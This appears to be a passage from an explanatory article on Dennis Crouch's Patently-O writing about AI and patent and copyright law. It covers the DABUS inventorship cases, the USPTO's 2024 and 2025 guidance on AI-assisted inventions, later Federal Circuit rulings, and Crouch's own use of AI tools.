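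Crouch suggested that the court stop using Rule 36 in USPTO appeals. A single judge could also block its use by refusing to agree. A losing party could ask for a rehearing or go to the Supreme Court, but might have to show that the missing opinion had made a difference, which is hard to do without knowing the court's reasons.

Litigants took up the argument almost immediately but have not yet succeeded. The Supreme Court declined to hear it in *Shore v. Lee* in 2017 and again in *ParkerVision v. TCL* in 2025. Those refusals did not decide whether the argument is right, but they left the Federal Circuit free to continue the practice. Macedo, the source of the old estimate about affidavits, was one of five lawyers who attacked the practice on Patently-O in 2024. Amster, Rothstein & Ebenstein's *Dennis Crouch’s Patently-O Daily Review* quotes their further point that the Supreme Court expects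 courts of appeals to explain their judgments well enough for it to review them.

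## How artificial intelligence entered the blog

Crouch was writing about AI on Patently-O by August 27, 2019, when he published "Artificial Intelligence (AI) Patents" and tagged it "inventorship", the legal question of whom a patent must name as inventor. Non-members can now see only the post's title. A request for public comments on patenting AI-assisted inventions probably prompted the post. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) issued the request that month, according to its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024). An older post, on a Senate hearing in April 2018, has the blog's "ai" tag, but its free opening is about other patent disputes. The tag doesn't reliably show when the coverage began, since the 2019 post lacks it.

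### DABUS and the word "whoever"

In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for US patents on two inventions and named his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor. Thaler said he could not properly name himself because DABUS had conceived the inventions on its own. The USPTO refused to examine the applications without a human inventor.

In April 2020, Crouch wrote about the patent office's refusal to accept a machine as an inventor. The office had relied partly on Section 101 of the Patent Act, which lets "whoever" invents something new and useful obtain a patent, and had cited a dictionary to show that "whoever" suggests a human being. Crouch replied that the Act's section on infringement also uses "whoever", although patent owners almost always sue companies rather than people. His reply rebuts that argument, but the office's position had other support. The Act separately defines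 an inventor as an "individual", and Crouch acknowledged that courts had repeatedly refused to accept companies as inventors. He added that the office had found no precedent about a thinking machine.

He also noticed an inconsistency in the Federal Circuit's decisions. In recent years the court had repeatedly equated the workings of a computer with human mental processes, which helps to defeat software patents because mental processes are unpatentable abstract ideas. Yet the court refused to recognize a computer as an inventor. Crouch called this refusal a "form of identity politics" and wondered how long it would last.

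The rule that an inventor must be human has lasted so far. The Federal Circuit ruled against Thaler in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Thaler also lost before the European Patent Office's Board of Appeal and appellate courts in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* (2026). South Africa granted a patent, but its law does not require its patent office to examine whether an invention deserves one.

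### The corporation as an inventive machine

Crouch's fullest treatment of inventorship from this period is "Legal Fictions and the Corporation as an Inventive Artificial Intelligence", a 2022 chapter in a research handbook edited by Ryan Abbott, the law professor who represented Thaler. A legal fiction is something the law treats as true, whether or not it is, to reach a result. For example, the law treats a corporation as a person that can own property and sue.

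A corporation resembles an inventive machine in that its research department can combine many employees' work into an invention that no single employee fully conceived. The company cannot be the inventor, so its lawyers have to find people to name. In *USPTO's "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" Policy*, Crouch later quoted the chapter's remark that it is easy to find someone with some relation to an innovation and "prop-up that human as the inventor". If that is right, some patents named inventors by convention long before anyone used AI.

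### The argument for AI as a joint inventor

In September 2022 Thaler asked the full Federal Circuit to rehear his case. Crouch (2022) used the occasion to argue, unlike Thaler, that AI systems often do enough that they would be joint inventors with people if the law allowed it.

He called this "unquestionable" but gave no example of an invention to which an AI had contributed that much. The claim was bold two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it is much easier to accept now.

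The usual objection to treating a computer as an inventor is that inventing requires conception, a definite and permanent idea of the whole invention, which perhaps no computer can form. Crouch answered that a joint inventor doesn't need to have an idea of the whole invention, and relied on *Dana-Farber v. Ono* (2020), a dispute over cancer treatment patents. As he described the case, two scientists, whom he called "our AI equivalents", supplied data and analysis, and a third then conceived the invention. The Federal Circuit held that all three were inventors because each had contributed substantially to what led to the conception.

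The case supports him only in part. Under the Federal Circuit's test from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), a joint inventor must contribute significantly to the invention, make a contribution that is not insignificant compared with the whole, and do more than explain what is already well known. So a joint inventor can lack the complete idea, but someone must still have it. This doesn't help Thaler, who said that DABUS had worked alone. *Dana-Farber* also leaves open what separates a collaborator from an instrument, since everyone involved was human. A microscope can supply the data that leads to an idea, but nobody names it as an inventor. Crouch's argument is stronger for the analysis, which an AI system can provide and a microscope does not.

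The next obstacle is the word "individual", which Congress added to the definition of an inventor in 2011. Crouch found nothing in the legislative history to suggest that Congress meant to exclude AI. Thaler's petition cited a dictionary definition of an individual as a "distinct, indivisible entity". Crouch had opened the post by describing himself as a collective of trillions of cells, and he asked whether an AI that was not an individual must be a collective.

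The Federal Circuit relied on the Supreme Court's explanation that "individual" normally means a human being, and said Thaler's policy arguments about encouraging innovation could not override clear text. Congress's silence about AI in 2011 does not show that it wanted the word to have an unusual meaning. The definition Crouch quoted is also a problem for his own proposal, because it describes a joint inventor as "any 1 of the individuals" who made the invention, so the same reading prevents an AI from being a joint inventor.

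Crouch's remaining argument came from the last sentence of Section 103, under which patentability "shall not be negated by the manner in which the invention was made". The Federal Circuit had confined the sentence to obviousness, the subject of that section. Crouch wrote that this limit "gets in my craw", because he had always read the sentence as a general statement of patent policy that should also apply to inventorship and eligibility. The history favors the court, because Congress added the sentence in 1952 to make clear that an invention could come from long toil as well as from a flash of genius. Even on Crouch's reading, the sentence concerns how someone made an invention and does not remove the separate requirement to name an inventor who is an individual.

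The argument therefore fails as an interpretation of the current statute, but it works better as a reason for Congress to change the definition. Crouch was realistic about Thaler's chances. No judge had dissented, so Thaler would need seven of the other nine active judges. Crouch was also disappointed by Judge Leonard Stark's opinion, which set aside the nature of invention as one of several "metaphysical matters" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Can't Be an "Inventor" Under the U.S. Patent Act*). He thought it read like the work of a trial judge applying settled law. Stark had been a trial judge for more than a decade, and this was his first precedential opinion on the Federal Circuit.

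### One compound under two sets of guidance

*Thaler* did not decide how patent law treats inventions that people make with AI's help. The USPTO has given two different answers to that question, and a hypothetical example shows how they differ.

Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks an enzyme involved in lung scarring. The system proposes 200 structures. Her laboratory makes the 20 that look easiest to produce, and one works. She applies for a patent on that molecule and names herself the sole inventor.

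The February 2024 guidance required at least one human to contribute significantly to each claim, as measured by the *Pannu* test. An AI could contribute just as much without preventing a patent. Designing a prompt around a specific problem to get a particular solution might be enough, but giving the system a general goal was not. Merely making the invention or showing that it worked, which patent lawyers call reduction to practice, was also not enough.

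The chemist would therefore probably have failed. She gave the AI a general goal, and her laboratory made and tested the results. She could have argued that conception occurred only when the experiment succeeded, which courts accept in some situations. Her case would have been stronger if she had written the prompt around a particular site on the enzyme or substantially altered the structure the AI proposed.

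The USPTO withdrew this guidance in November 2025. It issued the replacement on November 26 and formally published it two days later, according to Sterne Kessler's *IP Hot Topic*. The office now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database, and uses *Pannu* only to decide which of several humans are joint inventors. A person working alone with AI must meet the ordinary test of conception.

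In theory, this is harder for the chemist, because a significant contribution is no longer enough. She needs a definite and permanent idea of the complete molecule, which she didn't have when she wrote the prompt. After reading the output, she knew the exact structure, and a competent chemist could have made it. But it is unclear whether someone can conceive a molecule by reading about it. If a colleague had sent her the structure, the colleague would be the inventor. However, under the guidance, inventors may use AI to "generate ideas", and here there is no other human to name. The Congressional Research Service likewise concludes that the 2025 guidance is simpler but arguably less clear when an AI supplies some or all of the core idea.

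### "Don't ask, don't tell"

In practice the chemist would probably get her patent if the molecule met the other requirements. She would sign the required declaration that she believed she was the inventor, and the examiner would have little reason to question it.

Crouch objected to this in November 2025, calling the new guidance a "don't ask, don't tell" policy, after the former US military rule that let gay people serve if they kept their sexuality secret. In his view, the USPTO now presumes a human inventor whenever a person is willing to sign, which in practice repudiates *Thaler*. He thought the 2024 approach also had conceptual problems, since it allowed patents without complete human inventorship, but it at least gave the agency a standard to apply. He wrote that when nobody can verify who invented something, someone will always step forward to take the credit. The rest of the post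 is available only to members.

The USPTO says it applies one standard to every invention, whether or not anyone used AI. Masanka (2026) defends the change on similar grounds in *The Human Element*. She argues that *Pannu* compares the contributions of several people, so it was a mistake to use it for one person and a tool, and that the 2025 guidance creates no new law. This is a good answer to the complaint that the office changed the test, but a weaker one to Crouch's main concern, which is that nobody will check whether applicants meet it. The USPTO generally took applicants' word about inventorship before 2025 too, but the earlier guidance gave them specific questions to answer about their prompts and experiments. Knowingly signing a false declaration is a crime, but the chemist could sign one in good faith.

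Courts provide a more serious check, because the guidance does not bind them. In April 2026 the Federal Circuit decided *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, a case about deck railings. Bloomberg Law's *Inventorship Issue Dooms Railing Patents at Federal Circuit* (2026) reported that Fortress Iron had left a Chinese co-inventor off its patents. Nobody disputed who he was, but Fortress Iron could not find him to complete the procedure for correcting them. The court held that a patent naming the wrong inventors is invalid if the owner cannot correct the error.

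Lawyers quickly connected the decision with AI. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) warned patent owners that an AI might make a patentable contribution and still be impossible to name as an inventor. Volpe Koenig's *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor* uses this point to argue against the view Crouch took in 2022. It says that if courts accepted that AI systems can be true joint inventors, this would invalidate patents rather than broaden the law of inventorship. But this follows only if an AI counts as an omitted inventor. Under *Thaler*, an AI is not an "individual", so a patent that leaves it out may still list every inventor.

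If the chemist sues a competitor, it could demand her prompts and argue that she never conceived the molecule. If a court agreed, she could not name another person as the inventor instead, and the patent would be invalid. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) describes a related problem in which the records contain plenty of evidence of human activity but not of who conceived the invention. Masanka advises inventors to document how they shaped the result, for example through their prompts, their choice of training data or their changes to the output.

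So a patent owner who goes to court may well have to answer the question the USPTO did not ask. But most patents never reach court, and Crouch's criticism is strongest for those, because competitors may pay for a license or avoid the product without learning how the owner found it.

### Patents on machine learning

In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit considered whether someone can patent an AI technique, which is a separate question from whether an AI can invent. The patents covered the use of machine learning to draw up television network maps and event schedules. The court held that applying existing machine learning methods to a new kind of data is not eligible for a patent.

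The USPTO was moving the other way. In October 2025 Crouch (2025) described how its director, John Squires, had overturned a rejection of claims to AI training methods in *Ex parte Desjardins*. Squires wanted examiners to control patent quality through the rules on novelty, obviousness and description rather than use eligibility to exclude whole fields. Crouch called the Federal Circuit the main backstop against the office's experiments. That month he also published a guest post by Abbott defending *Recentive*. Abbott argued that inventors could already patent real technical improvements in AI, and that a Senate bill to widen eligibility would bring back patents on claims that amount to "do it with AI".

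Crouch has since examined whether Squires's approach works. The office had invited applicants to answer eligibility rejections with sworn technical evidence. In a February 2026 post, *Tie Goes to the Runner?*, Crouch went through several hundred declarations and found seven aimed specifically at eligibility. None had yet led to an allowance, some applicants had received further rejections, and most were still waiting. Seven is a very small sample, as he recognized, and three months is a short time in patent prosecution.

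The same month, the Federal Circuit applied *Recentive* to a Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute patent on natural language processing, which the institute's licensee had asserted against Amazon's Alexa. Crouch titled his post "The Recentive Ratchet". Non-members can read his account of the ruling but not his analysis. In another February post, Crouch noted the court's position that it need not defer to the USPTO on eligibility. Applicants who benefit from the office's lenient approach therefore run much the same risk as the chemist.

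### Copyright and the limits of regulation

Crouch has also followed the copyright disputes over AI. *Headnote Wars in the AI Space* (Crouch, 2025) covers the appeal in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search engine on 25,000 commissioned memoranda. Many contained questions adapted from headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a case, in Thomson Reuters's legal database, Westlaw. Although Ross's users never saw the headnotes, Judge Stephanos Bibas held in February 2025 that the training was not fair use. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* describes this as the first US ruling on whether AI training is fair use.

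In the free opening of his post, Crouch sets out the facts and the two questions Ross raised in the appeals court. Ross asked whether a short paraphrase of a judge's holding can be copyrighted at all, and whether fair use covers internal training that produces no infringing output. Only members can read Crouch's own analysis. "Where US Courts Stand on AI Training" (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that the appeals court also ruled against fair use in September 2026, but distinguished Ross's tool from generative AI.

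Thaler, meanwhile, had asked the Supreme Court to allow copyright in a picture made by another of his AI systems. In February 2026 Crouch drew attention to an argument in Thaler's reply brief. The Copyright Act defines an anonymous work as one on whose copies "no natural person is identified as author". Crouch asked why Congress would need this category if every author had to be a natural person. At least on the words he quoted, the category would still cover books whose human authors left their names off, because the definition concerns whom the copies identify rather than who wrote the work.

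His broadest work on AI is "Using Intellectual Property to Regulate Artificial Intelligence", which the Missouri Law Review published in 2024. It grew partly out of "AI and Society: Government, Policy, and the Law", a symposium he co-organized that March. In his summary on the blog, Crouch argues that intellectual property rights influence what AI developers build but are poorly suited to regulating AI directly. A patent or copyright gives its owner a claim against people who use the protected material, but it provides no obvious way to deal with biased algorithms, loss of privacy or the concentration of power in a few technology companies. Trade secrets can make regulation harder, because a company may use them to withhold information that outside reviewers need.

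### Using AI to write about patents

By April 2024 Crouch was also trying AI tools in his own work. Crouch (2024) told readers that he had worked on machine learning since college in the 1990s, but the power of large language models had surprised him. He had asked tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to write whole blog posts, but most attempts failed because the posts lacked insight and contained made-up material. He had switched to writing a first draft himself and then refining it.

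He found AI more useful for sorting documents. In February 2026 he released SCOTUSGate, a website that tracks petitions to the Supreme Court. It had more than 1,000 pending cases at the time. The site uses AI and older text-analysis tools to extract the legal questions from each petition and label them by topic. Crouch had built the first version in 2024 for his own daily use, after the site he relied on went offline.
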